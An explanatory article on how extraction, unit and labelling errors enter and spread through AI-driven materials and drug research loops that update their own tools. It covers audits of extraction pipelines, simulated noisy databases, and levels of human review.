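# How errors spread in AI research loops that refine their own tools without human review

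## What a self-refining research loop is and how an error can travel through it

A self-refining research loop is a software system that gathers data on a scientific question, uses the data to update its own tools, uses the tools to choose what to study next, and repeats. The tools usually include a language model that reads papers, a statistical model that predicts properties nobody has measured, and the prompts and code that connect them. One full pass, from gathering data to updating the tools, is called a cycle. Much of the work on these loops comes from chemistry and materials science, where experiments are expensive and useful data are scattered across old articles. The weakness of the design is that errors the loop made in earlier cycles can enter the data it uses to update its tools.

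### The stages of the loop

Imagine a loop that searches for polymers with a high glass transition temperature, the temperature at which a hard plastic turns soft.

| Stage | Input | Output | A possible slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read papers | Search terms, articles | Clean text and tables | The file converter drops a minus sign |
| Extract records | Clean text, a prompt | Records | The extractor stores kelvins as °C |
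| Train the predictor | Records | A model that estimates the temperature for untested polymers | The model learns inflated values for one polymer family |
| Rank candidates | Estimates for many polymers | A shortlist | Poor polymers come out on top |
| Test or simulate | The shortlist | Measured or computed values | A simulation runs with the wrong settings |
| Write results back | New values | A larger dataset | A value lands under the wrong polymer |
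| Revise the tools | Dataset, scores, logs | New prompts, code or model weights | A new prompt makes the unit mistake routine |

*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) estimates the materials literature at around ten million publications and describes how nearly every pipeline processes it. A program finds relevant articles through services such as CrossRef and downloads them, ideally as XML files, which preserve sections and tables. If only a PDF exists, the program has to reconstruct that structure. It then repairs subscripts, units and formulas and splits the text into passages. The extractor, which consists of the language model and its prompts and code, turns the passages into records. Each record contains one value and the details needed to interpret it. For example, a record might give the glass transition temperature of polystyrene as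 100 °C, with a heating rate of 10 °C per minute and the source paper. Sundaram and colleagues warn that a truncated article or garbled formula at the cleaning stage carries over into every record downstream.

Training, ranking and testing follow a scheme that researchers call active learning, which Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) review in *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery*. The predictor trains on the records and gives, for each candidate x, an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A formula then combines the two into one score. A common choice is the upper confidence bound,

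UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x),

where the constant κ sets how strongly the search favours the unknown. With κ = 1, a polymer with an estimate of 140 ± 20 °C scores 160 and goes ahead of one with an estimate of 150 ± 5 °C, which scores 155. An experiment or a simulation supplies the real value for the winner, and the loop adds that value to its training data. Since the predictor's scores determine which measurements the loop collects next, a wrong record can affect a good deal more than the estimate for its own polymer.

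Revising the tools can mean retraining the predictor or editing the harness, which is the prompts, tool definitions, stored memories and code around the language model that let it act. Few published systems cover every stage in the table.

### Data, scores and errors

Suppose the polymer loop tries twenty versions of its extraction prompt on 200 records that a person has checked against the papers (a gold set) and keeps the version that scores best. The winner's score on those records is a validation score. Because the loop used that score to choose the winner, some of its lead is probably due to luck. A fair estimate needs a held-out test, which uses other records whose answers the loop never sees and scores the winner on them once, after the choice is final. Neither set may overlap with the training data, which the predictor learns from.

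That separation can be hard to guarantee. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a chemistry agent, a language model that works toward a goal by calling software tools step by step. They trained eight of its prediction tools only on the training part of their benchmark, so those tools could not have memorised test answers. Two more tools ran on models behind an IBM service, and the team could not establish what data those models had been trained on. They inferred indirectly that any leak was probably small, since a similar model retrained on the training part alone scored about the same.

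A laboratory measurement is an outside signal, meaning information the loop did not produce itself. If the loop trains on the predictor's estimate for an unmeasured polymer as though it were a measurement, that estimate becomes a pseudo-label. Measurements and pseudo-labels look alike in a dataset unless the loop also keeps provenance, which traces each record to its source and the steps that produced it.

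Errors differ in whether more data will cure them. A random error is independent of the errors in other records, as when the extractor misreads a digit in one table. A systematic error repeats in the same direction, as when the extractor takes kelvins for degrees Celsius throughout and every affected value comes out 273 too high. If n records of one quantity share a bias b and also carry independent random errors with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their average is

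b² + s²/n.

With s = 20 °C and n = 100, the typical random error of the average shrinks to 2 °C, but the bias stays at 273 °C however many papers the loop reads. Because the records agree with one another, comparing them doesn't reveal the bias.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnostic study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a real case of a systematic error. An agent had to compute the forecast error of a weather model called Aurora. After its code crashed, the agent fixed half of the faulty formula, but the other half still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This made every absolute error figure √(240/121), or about 1.41, times the correct value. One figure, for example, was 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. Ratios between models were still correct because the factor cancels, so the agent's conclusion that Aurora beat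 its rival still looked sound. The agent did not catch the bug when it reviewed its own work.

### How far a mistake reaches

A small error can ruin one run without affecting anything outside it. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), a September article in the trade publications PharmaVoice and BioPharma Dive, opens with a chemistry agent asked whether a molecule has a known hepatobiliary (liver or bile duct) side effect. The case very probably comes from the ChemToolAgent study, which includes the same question and a full log of the agent's steps.

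The question gave the molecule as a SMILES string, a standard way of writing a chemical structure as text. The agent correctly chose a side-effect predictor but put the label "SMILES:" in front of the string, so the tool returned an invalid-string error. The agent tried to repair the string with a second tool but left the label in place and got the same error. It then dropped the specialised tools and asked a general-purpose chatbot, giving it only a description of a compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures" instead of the string. The string encodes two glaucoma drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, and neither contains an isothiazolone ring, so the handover introduced a second mistake. The chatbot returned general cautions about compounds of that kind, and the agent answered yes, which was incorrect.

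The case illustrates the error well but is weak evidence of how common it is. Yu and colleagues analysed 102 failures on that benchmark and attributed more than 99% of them to the tools themselves, so at most one had another cause. The agent also answered only 70% of the side-effect questions correctly, so even a correct call to the predictor might have failed. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but mangled molecules still occur. *DrugCoding* (2026), which compares programming agents for drug discovery, reports 111 actions with a wrong molecule string or molecule pair for its own agent and between 398 and 494 for each of three others.

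Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the average effect of one early error. Seven language models worked through tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, once undisturbed and once after Gurram's program had replaced one value in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the sabotaged run produced no error messages, the rise was 44.7 percentage points, though this comparison is descriptive rather than a clean experiment because the subset was selected after the fact. The models were weak by the standards of late 2026, as their 52.4% error rate without sabotage shows, and the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger ones.

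About a quarter of the sabotaged runs still ended correctly, so an error does not always spoil the final result. *Mozi* (2026), a paper on a drug-discovery agent with quality checks between stages, treats errors as multiplying: if the agent starts from a protein variant unrelated to the disease, every later computation is worthless. In the simplest version of that model, a run of 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, is right throughout only 36% of the time. This assumes that no later step repairs an earlier error. Later steps sometimes do, but they need evidence that does not depend on the faulty step. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, includes a run in which Claude Opus 5 redrew a molecule with the spatial arrangement around one atom (a stereocentre) inverted. Each later file conversion copied the inversion. The agent ran many checks but did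 not catch the error, because every check relied on the same redrawn molecule.

Nothing in these examples is kept after the run ends. For a mistake to pass from one cycle to the next, the loop has to store something that later cycles use, such as a record, code, a memory or new model weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. By its definition, ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent with 18 tools, becomes self-improving only when its set of tools, or its way of choosing among them, changes from task to task. Now suppose that the drug agent's "yes" had gone into a side-effect database, and that the side-effect predictor had trained on it. A later run could send a correctly formatted string and still get the wrong answer, with no stray label or error message to reveal the mistake. Drift occurs when a loop adds such errors cycle after cycle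 and its data or tools gradually move away from the truth.

The size of a mistake is a poor predictor of how far it will spread. The stray label was only seven characters long, but it disrupted every step after it. In another ChemToolAgent run, the agent overlooked that a question concerned carbon-13 and gave a frequency difference of 30.7 kHz, about four times the correct 7.73 kHz. In a third, the agent ruled out option B in its written analysis, then chose it in its final line. Both answers were wrong, but neither error spread, because no later step used the answer and no tool changed because of it.

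### Who reviews the changes

Whether a stored mistake survives depends partly on whether a person looks at it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort systems by who validates a change:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
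- In a closed loop, the system generates, accepts and applies its own changes, and nobody reviews them.

The term "closed-loop" can be confusing. Chen, Wan and colleagues use it in their materials review for any system that feeds results back into its model, whether or not a person is monitoring it. The stricter meaning, in which no person is monitoring the system, is more useful for studying whether errors get caught.

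The July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu covers 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026. Searches on seven themes found 871 of them, and a second, targeted round added 379 on topics that the first round had covered thinly. Of the total, 393 papers are about systems that improve while in use, 340 about systems that train on data or rewards they generate, 318 about the evaluators that judge improvement, 139 about automated research itself, and 60 about theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of the papers study systems with a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every category.

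That finding deserves some caution. Keyword rules did much of the sorting, and a single annotator made the corrections. The corpus is a sample that favours recent and busy recent topics, and roughly 54 of the 379 added papers were irrelevant. It includes work inside the leading companies only where they have published it, so it probably misses some of the most autonomous systems. The middle category, auditing outcomes, is also very broad. It covers both a researcher who reads one table of results at the end of a project and one who inspects every tenth change, though only the second has much chance of noticing a bad record.

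Working systems tend to automate some stages and leave others to people. Robotic laboratories such as A-Lab in Berkeley automate the testing. *ReTRACE* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to synthesise a molecule. Chemists revise the plan before anyone carries it out. The plans for both test compounds needed changes. For one, the chemists changed the strategy for protecting reactive groups and moved a key coupling reaction earlier. For the other, they kept the core sequence and adjusted a starting material and some conditions.

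MAGI, the drug-design agent in *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), also handles part of the tool-revision stage. Between rounds, it adjusts the weights it uses to score candidate molecules, while each round's prompt supplies the project chemistry, objectives and guardrails. The system logs every version of its scoring setup, so a person can later trace which weights favoured which molecule. It also logs operational errors such as malformed input, timeouts and failed jobs, and counts a recovery only if the intended operation eventually succeeds. The drug agent's fallback to a chatbot would not count, because the side-effect prediction never ran. A well-formed string for the wrong molecule might not trigger any of these operational errors.

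## How wrong values enter when a language model reads the literature

Errors in numbers taken from papers can go unnoticed, just as errors in molecule strings can. If the extractor records a plausible value with a valid unit under the wrong crystal, no program crashes, and the predictor trains on the wrong value. A laboratory at the New Jersey Institute of Technology has documented many such errors while building a database of electro-optic materials, which are crystals whose refractive index changes under an applied voltage. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors by the stage that produced them. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026) describes the pipeline.

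The database centres on Pockels coefficients, which measure how strongly a crystal's refractive index responds to voltage, in picometres per volt (pm/V). Because the response depends on direction, one crystal can have up to 18 coefficients, which papers label r₃₃, r₄₁ and so on. Each coefficient also depends on temperature, strain and wavelength, and on whether the crystal was free to deform during the measurement (unclamped) or held rigid (clamped). A usable record needs the label and all these conditions, so the extractor can copy a number correctly and still produce a wrong record if any of them is wrong or missing.

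### Five points of entry

Several examples in this section come from early versions of the pipeline, some of which used fixed rules instead of a language model. These examples show how each kind of error arises, but not how often it occurs.

Some values are already wrong in the paper because an author mistyped a digit or miscopied an older result. According to Manoj and colleagues, a much more common hazard is a correct value that an author quotes from earlier work. For example, a paper on another material quoted r₄₁ of gallium arsenide for comparison. If the extractor stores such a value as a new measurement, the database counts the old result twice, often under the citing paper's material and conditions.

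Conversion from PDF comes next, and cleaning up the converted text can introduce new errors. An early step in the electro-optic pipeline, meant to repair spacing, turned the formula BaTiO₃ (barium titanate) into "Ba Ti O", and every later stage worked on the damaged text.

Even an undamaged file can give different results in a different layout. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, ran twelve variants of five extraction tools on the preprint and publisher's versions of 200 papers. One tool scored 27% on the publisher's files and 18% on the preprints, on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. Another did better on the preprints. These gaps are about as large as the statistical uncertainty, but the team found a mechanism that could cause them. Some tools cut a paper into chunks and pass the language model only the chunks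 that best match a query. The team took a paper containing the phrase "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)" and gave the tools 37 progressively longer excerpts around it. As the excerpts took in more irrelevant text, the chunk with the answer could drop out of the selection and then return in a longer excerpt.

Once the text is clean, the extractor has to match each number to the right property and material. In an earlier run, a coefficient of 110 pm/V for cadmium telluride, far above any reported value, entered the electro-optic database. The "110" came from ⟨110⟩, the crystal direction along which the researchers had cleaved their samples. The coefficient in the same paper was 15.5 pm/V.

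Inconsistent and ambiguous names make binding harder. Sundaram and colleagues point out that "lithium cobalt oxide", "LCO" and "LiCoO₂" are the same compound, while "strength" can mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength. Papers on new crystals also mention well-known ones dozens of times for comparison. To identify a paper's subject, Datta's pipeline weights a mention in the title 44 times as heavily as one in the body. This works only for materials in the pipeline's vocabulary. Before Datta added the mixed crystal PZN–PT to the vocabulary, the pipeline filed PZN–PT measurements under lead titanate, one of the crystal's two ingredients.

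A language model can extract a value correctly but lose or change the conditions under which it was measured. An early version of the pipeline read "5 kV/cm", an electric field strength, as a temperature of 5 K. A coefficient measured at cryogenic temperature, near a phase transition or in a strained film can be ten or a hundred times the ordinary room-temperature value, so a good measurement recorded with the wrong condition can be misleading. The team later had the extractor keep conditions in the paper's own words, but the step that converted those words into numbers made new mistakes. It changed "below 50 K" to exactly 50 K and "partially relaxed" to a strain of exactly zero, and it gave a compressive strain of 0.88% the sign of a tensile one.

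Unit conversion is the last of the five sources of wrong values. A reference paper on potassium niobate lists piezoelectric coefficients, which describe how much a crystal deforms in an electric field, in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton. The pipeline copied the digits for four of them but labelled the values pm/V. Since 1 pm/V equals 10⁻¹² coulombs per newton, all four were ten times too small. Differences in notation can cause similar errors. A certain shear coefficient is twice as large in one convention as in another, so a value copied between them without conversion is wrong by a factor of two.

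Invented values are rarer in this material than public discussion of language models might suggest. Manoj and colleagues confirmed no cases. Their pipeline held back three values because they did not appear verbatim in the source passage.

### The electro-optic audit

The pipeline's most recent production run, in September 2026, processed 49 PDFs. GPT-4o, an older model, extracted values from the papers page by page for under ten US cents per paper. Fixed programs handled two kinds of table that the model reads poorly. The pipeline set three papers aside as out of scope, and 43 papers yielded 816 candidate values.

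Each candidate then went through a filter the team calls the verification gate. It accepts a value only if it recognises the label, the unit suits the property, the number lies within a wide physical range, and the result appears to be the paper's own. For one class of crystals, it also rejects coefficients that symmetry forbids. The gate accepted 414 values, held 215 for review and rejected 187. The most common problem, found in 195 values, was a corrupted, missing or unrecognised label. Another 86 were cited or comparison values. Of the accepted values, 352 came from the language model and 62 from the table programs.

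Datta compared the output that passed the gate with a gold set of 303 values read by hand from 16 of the papers. A record counted as correct only if it matched on five things: the value, the material, the component, the clamped or unclamped condition, and the physical contribution the number describes (electronic, ionic, piezoelectric or total). By that standard, 51% of the records were correct (a precision of 0.51), and the run recovered 48% of the values in the gold set (a recall of 0.48).

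The model extracted correct numbers more often than fully correct records. On an earlier run, precision was 0.74 when only the number had to match, and nearly half of the incorrect records held the right number in the wrong slot. A range check is unlikely to catch these errors, because the coefficient is still a plausible size under the wrong label.

Manoj and colleagues also took the 112 accepted values from three reference papers, on barium titanate, potassium niobate and lithium niobate, and compared each with a curated list. They found 64 that matched in every field and 30 that were demonstrably defective:

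- Eleven had the right number under the wrong component label.
- Two had an unclamped label on a clamped value.
- Four were the potassium niobate coefficients with the unit error.
- Thirteen were impossible or contradicted themselves. Some had labels that the crystal's symmetry forbids, and five stiffness constants were a hundred times smaller than the source text stored beside them.

The remaining 18 differed from the list or did not appear in it, but the team could not prove them wrong. The audit counted only proven defects, while the gold-set comparison counted every mismatch. This is one reason the defect rate can be 27% when precision is about one half.

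Neither figure estimates the error rate across the whole database. The audit was a stress test on three old, dense papers that crowd electro-optic, elastic, piezoelectric and optical constants into shared tables, and one of the papers is a scan. Manoj and colleagues expect a lower rate for a typical modern paper. Datta chose the 16 papers behind the gold set to cover the situations an extractor meets, not as a random sample. One is a review of a crystal whose coefficient of about 2,200 pm/V exists only under a bias field. It contributes no Pockels value to the gold set and tests whether the pipeline wrongly accepts one.

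When the team added a second pass over images of each paper's pages, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43, but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38 because the model produced coefficients from figures and diagrams that contained none.

### Other extractors and other definitions of an error

Three further studies measured extraction on different kinds of data. Ning and colleagues extracted band gaps, the energies that separate a material's bound electrons from its conducting ones. *Automated Extraction of Material Properties Using LLM-Based AI Agents* (Ghosh and Tewari, 2025) covers thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues, 2026) covers laboratory results on PROTACs and molecular glues, two types of drugs that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. The F1 score in the table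 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Data | Papers checked | Model | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electro-optic coefficients | 16, chosen for variety | GPT-4o | Value, material, component, clamping, contribution | Precision 0.51, recall 0.48 |
| Band gaps | 200, random | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Kimi-k1.5; two tools used none of these | Full material description, value, unit, qualifiers such as "about" | Best precision 0.53, best recall 0.20 |
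| Thermoelectric properties | 50 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Value within 1%, temperature within 1 K if known | Precision 0.89, recall 0.89 |
| PROTAC assays | 15 | GPT-5 | Compound, target, recruited enzyme, assay type, cell line | F1 0.93 |
| Molecular glue assays | 7 | GPT-5 | The same five fields | F1 0.98 |

Newer models are probably much better, but the rows measure different things, so they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. In the protein study, a record counts as found if the five identifying fields match, and the measured values get a separate score. A PROTAC record can therefore match while its drug concentration is wrong. Scores can also depend heavily on which fields must match. PROTAC-DB, an existing database that people curate by hand, scored 0.00 on the five-field test because most of its entries lack the assay type or cell line. It scored 0.69 when only compound, target and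 recruited enzyme had to match.

Ning and colleagues were strict in another way, counting "1.45 eV" as an error when the paper printed "~1.45 eV". They also drew their papers at random, and only 37 of the 200 contained a band gap. Across all twelve variants, the most frequent error was a real number from the paper that was not a band gap (461 cases), followed by a material for which the paper gave no band gap (394), an incomplete description of the material (294) and a value or material absent from the paper (265). Wrong units (40) and swapped pairs (14) were rare. The three variants that ran on Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, produced about 63% of the wrong records, so the totals reflect that model more than extraction in general.

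The thermoelectric dataset, the largest of the group, contains 27,822 records from about 10,000 articles and cost $112 in model fees. Ghosh and Tewari used XML or HTML files instead of PDFs. If the precision on their 50 test papers holds for the rest, roughly one value in ten is wrong. Results were worse for fields that require chemical judgement. GPT-4.1 Mini scored an F1 of only 0.56 on doping type, which describes how added impurities change a material's conduction.

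The prompt also greatly affected the scores. On the molecular glue papers, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with the starting prompt and 0.98 after an automated procedure refined it using expert-annotated examples. Rao and colleagues selected the winning prompt on the same seven papers and warn that 0.98 may be optimistic. The 0.93 score on the PROTAC papers is more trustworthy because those papers weren't used for tuning. The team also checked samples of records missing from the older databases and judged 92 of 100 glue records and 33 of 40 PROTAC records correct. Because the PROTAC sample was so small, the true share of correct PROTAC records could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%.

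Gold sets also contain errors. Rao and colleagues revised about 5% of theirs after the extractor's output differed from it and rereading the articles showed that the extractor was right. This check improves the gold set, but it can't catch a mistake that the annotators and the extractor both made.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, date from 2025 and scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the glue papers. Models of late 2026 are considerably stronger and should misread fewer labels and tables, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to what a loop built today would achieve. The kinds of error will probably change more slowly than the rates, because many of them come from how scientists write papers.

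### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Suppose five papers report the same coefficient, and the extractor has an independent 20% chance of misreading each one. Three or more of the five records will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, most of the records are correct, and the median of the five is close to the truth. But if the extractor misreads a notation that all five papers use, the median is wrong too. An extractor that misreads 20% of values independently can therefore produce a better database than one that misreads only 5%, if those errors all come from misreading the same notation.

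The errors in the four potassium niobate coefficients were of this kind. A misunderstanding about one unit made every value that depended on it wrong. In another case, software assigned a default material to every record in a batch.

The published medians of the thermoelectric dataset suggest the same kind of error on a larger scale. A material's figure of merit, ZT, equals its power factor times the temperature, divided by its thermal conductivity. With the dataset's median ZT of 0.75 and median conductivity of 1.07 W/mK, the power factor at temperatures between 300 and 800 K should be around 0.001 to 0.003 W/mK². The reported median is 2.0, about a thousand times too high, as would happen if values in milliwatts were labelled as watts without being converted. The medians come from different subsets of records, so they need not fit the formula exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold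 difference. Ghosh and Tewari do not mention the discrepancy and attribute the highest power factors largely to well-optimised families of compounds. Their accuracy test could not have revealed the discrepancy, because it covered ZT, thermal conductivity and the Seebeck coefficient (the voltage per degree of temperature difference) but not the power factor.

Copied values can also create false agreement. If ten papers quote one measurement and the extractor stores each as a new result, the database appears to contain ten independent results. Averaging them doesn't reduce the original measurement's random error, and if that measurement was wrong, the copies can outweigh a later, correct one. Duplicates also arise inside the pipeline. In some crystals, symmetry makes two components equal, and the electro-optic pipeline merges their labels. When a paper listed both components, the pipeline counted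 one measurement twice, which affected 12 records.

Outvoting a wrong value also requires enough records for the same material. A database that Datta assembled over several runs has 448 records for 22 materials. Barium titanate accounts for 149 of them, while five materials, including gallium phosphide and silicon carbide, have one record each. For those five, there is no other record to offset even a purely random error. This matters for a research loop because it searches for unusual materials, which few people have measured.

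Errors also cluster by paper, which makes an average rate misleading. In the PROTAC dataset that Rao and colleagues released, 24 of the 29 missing records came from a single article, 21 of them from five compounds in one dense supplementary table. Most of the invalid records were wrong because the extractor had put a related number, such as the degradation at a single concentration, in the field for the maximum degradation a drug can achieve. Such numbers look right and would tend to be too low, since the degradation at one concentration cannot exceed the maximum.

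### Records that look identical but disagree

A database can also mislead a predictor even when every number in it is correct. Datta mentions a theoretical study of barium titanate that prints a full set of Pockels coefficients for each of several lattice constants, the spacings between repeating units of the crystal. If the extractor stores the coefficients without the lattice constants, the database will contain several records with the same material, component and source but different values. A predictor would then receive identical inputs with contradictory answers and no data to explain the difference.

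Manoj and colleagues measure this problem with the indistinguishable fraction, Φ. They group records that share the material, the component, the source paper and a chosen set of recorded conditions. A group is in conflict if its largest value exceeds its smallest by more than 10%, ignoring signs. Then

Φ = (records in conflicting groups) / (all records).

If three of ten records have values of 20, 21 and 60 pm/V but are identical in every other recorded field, and the other seven have no conflicts, Φ is 0.3. All three count, including the two that nearly agree, because nothing in the database justifies preferring those two.

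The team computed Φ for the 232 electro-optic records that the gate accepted. It was 39%, or about 90 records, when they used every recorded condition and provenance field. It rose to 47% with only temperature, strain, wavelength and clamping, 54% with the inputs of one of the laboratory's own modelling studies, and 72% with temperature and strain alone. Φ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which fields were used to compute it.

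Φ needs no gold set, so it is easy to compute for any database, but it is not an error rate. A conflict can come from a missing condition or a mislabeled value, and Φ does not distinguish the two. It also misses a lone record whose temperature was dropped, because there is no second record to conflict with it. Φ probably misses many such records here, since only 50 of the 232 have complete information on temperature and strain, 107 have part of it, and 75 have none.

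The protein study found the same weakness in a much newer model. GPT-5 extracted the main measurements from the PROTAC papers accurately, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97. But its recall was 0.65 for the treatment time at maximum degradation, and its precision was 0.62 for the concentration. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules, because the annotators recorded a time only where the paper explicitly tied it to a measurement, while the extractor sometimes inferred one from context. Rao and colleagues checked these inferences and found them reasonable.

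A stronger model can connect a value to a condition that appears three pages away, but it can't recover a condition that the paper omits. Extracting more values doesn't help if their conditions are missing. Manoj and colleagues describe an improvement to the extractor that added records from one paper on bismuth ferrite. The new values lacked the conditions needed to tell them apart, and the usable information from that paper fell to zero.

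## What wrong values do to the predictor and to its choice of candidates

The harm a wrong record does to the predictor depends mostly on how wrong it is. Training usually adjusts the model to minimise the loss, which is the sum of its squared errors over all records, and squaring gives the largest errors most of the weight. For properties that range from a few units to several thousand, modellers usually take base-10 logarithms first, so an error of one unit on that scale, called a decade, is a factor of ten.

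### How one record bends a fit

A crystal with a true Pockels coefficient of 100 pm/V has a value of 2 on the log scale. If a unit mistake stores the coefficient as 100,000 pm/V, the recorded value is 5. When the model predicts the true value, this record is off by 3 and adds 3² = 9 to the loss. A clean record is off only by ordinary measurement scatter, which Manoj and colleagues set at about 0.043 decades, or 10%, in a simulated database, so it adds 0.043² ≈ 0.0019. The wrong record adds as much to the loss as roughly 5,000 clean ones.

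During training, each record pulls the prediction towards its own value in proportion to its error, not the square of its error, so the wrong record pulls about 70 times as hard as a clean one (3 ÷ 0.043). The clean records also pull in both directions, so their effects largely cancel.

The figure of 5,000 assumes that the model fits the clean records to within measurement scatter. If it misses them by 0.13 decades, which is closer to the simulated predictors' error on new materials, each clean record adds about 0.017 to the total squared error and the ratio falls to about 530. Milder mistakes have much less effect. A clamped coefficient filed as unclamped might be off by a factor of two, which adds 0.09, as much as about 50 clean records fitted to within measurement scatter.

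The damage spreads to other materials because a predictor gives similar materials similar predictions. Manoj and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a model made of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree sorts the materials into groups and shifts each group's predictions by part of the group's average remaining error. If a group holds twenty records and one is three decades (a factor of 1,000) too high, the average error is 3/20 = 0.15 decades, and repeated shifts leave all twenty predictions about 41% too high. Later trees may separate the wrong record from most of the group, which makes the predictions even worse for the few materials still grouped with it.

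### A database with known errors

In a real database nobody knows exactly which records are wrong, so Manoj and colleagues built an artificial one. It has 400 imaginary materials, each described by six numbers that stand in for composition and structure. A fixed formula turns those numbers into the true value of a property, and a random term of about 0.12 decades adds variation that the six numbers can't explain. They then simulated papers that report the property. Just over half of the materials appear in only one paper and about 6% appear in more than ten, for a total of about 1,300 records.

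Finally, the program corrupts a chosen share of the records with seven kinds of error. Six also appeared in the electro-optic work: unit slips, misread digits, swapped labels, misfiled materials, lost conditions and copied values. The seventh is invented values.

The team trained predictors on 80% of the materials and compared the predictors' estimates for the other 20% with the true values. The table gives the average error over ten random databases in which 15% of the records are wrong.

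| Training method | Average error (decades) | Increase over error-free data |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free records only | 0.132 | – |
| All records, squared error | 0.175 | 32% |
| One median value per material | 0.171 | 30% |
| All records, robust loss | 0.153 | 16% |
| All records, suspicious ones given less weight | 0.140 | 6% |
| Automatic cleaning first | 0.136 | 3% |

An average error of 0.132 decades is a factor of 1.36, and 0.175 is a factor of 1.50, so the predictor gets worse but remains usable. Taking the median hardly helps, because most materials have only one report. The robust loss grows more slowly for large errors, which limits the influence of any one record. It recovers about half of the lost accuracy at a 15% error rate but almost none at 30%. It also treats correct but unusual values the same way as wrong ones. On data with no errors, cleaning removed some good records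 and raised the average error slightly, from 0.132 to 0.139 decades.

The effect on rankings was much larger. When 15% of records were wrong, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values in the database, or about 18, compared with three if the errors had been spread evenly. When 5% were wrong, the share was still 39%. Cleaning reduced the 89% share to 1%.

These are the largest reported values, not the predictor's top picks. A loop that ranks materials by their stored values would select these materials directly. A predictor smooths out some of the errors, and Manoj and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes would appear at the top of its ranking.

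Because the true values are known, an artificial database can show which kinds of error do the most damage and which training methods resist them, but not how much damage to expect in a real database. The team chose the mix of errors to resemble its electro-optic work but did not estimate it from that work, and warns against treating the percentages as predictions. Two of its choices raise the share of errors in the top twenty. Some unit shifts multiply a value by 1,000, and every lost condition multiplies a value by 2.5 to 20. A database whose errors are mostly small, or mostly make values too low, would have fewer of them in its top twenty.

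The 15% error rate is realistic. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports a hand check of 120 extracted polymer records, which found at least one wrong field in 19 of them (16%). But many of those errors were vague property labels, omitted units or missed number ranges, which need not produce extreme values.

The results from the electro-optic records are consistent with the simulation. When the team skipped the step that compares reports of the same quantity and trained with nearly equal weights, the predictor's skill fell from 0.456 to 0.373. Skill is the fraction by which the predictor's average error is lower than that of a baseline that always guesses the mean.

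### Conflicting labels in drug data

Drug research offers evidence from much larger collections. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (Landrum and Riniker, 2024) used ChEMBL, a public database, to compare IC50 values for the same compound and protein from different laboratory tests, or assays. IC50 is the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response. In 27% of the pairs of measurements, the two values differed by more than a factor of ten. Kendall's τ, which measures rank agreement, was 0.51 between assays, so two assays put about three in four pairs of compounds in the same order.

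Much of that disagreement comes from different test conditions, not mistakes. Requiring the recorded conditions to match raised τ to 0.71 but excluded almost 99% of the data. Before making any of these comparisons, Landrum and Riniker had removed pairs that were exactly equal, which they treat as copies of one measurement, and pairs that were exactly 1,000-fold apart, which they treat as copies with a unit error.

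For Kᵢ, a second measure of potency, stricter matching lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.27, because the remaining data included 32 assays on one enzyme with inconsistent results. The papers reporting these assays shared a corresponding author. Removing 239 overlapping assays, including these 32, raised agreement to 0.67. Landrum and Riniker could confirm the problem only by going back to the original papers.

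New collections still contain large disagreements between repeat measurements. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) has exact measurements for 1.81 million drug–protein interactions. It flags 18,248 of them, about 1%, because repeat measurements differ by at least a factor of 100. The rate among interactions with repeat measurements must be higher, since interactions measured only once can't be flagged this way.

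*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) measures how much such noise harms a model that separates active compounds from inactive ones. It uses the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one. Differences between laboratories accounted for a loss of 0.124 in AUROC, about as much as flipping 20% of the labels at random. Swapping labels among compounds tested on the same protein lowered the AUROC by about 0.058 for every 10% of labels swapped.

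Removing some training data can improve a model. *AssayMatch* (2025) ranks training assays by how much they should help with a given new assay. For two common types of model, training without the least informative 10% of samples gave better results than training on all of them.

### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the best material has a further problem, even when every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to be one whose estimate came out too high by chance, so a person who follows the advice will, on average, get less value than estimated.

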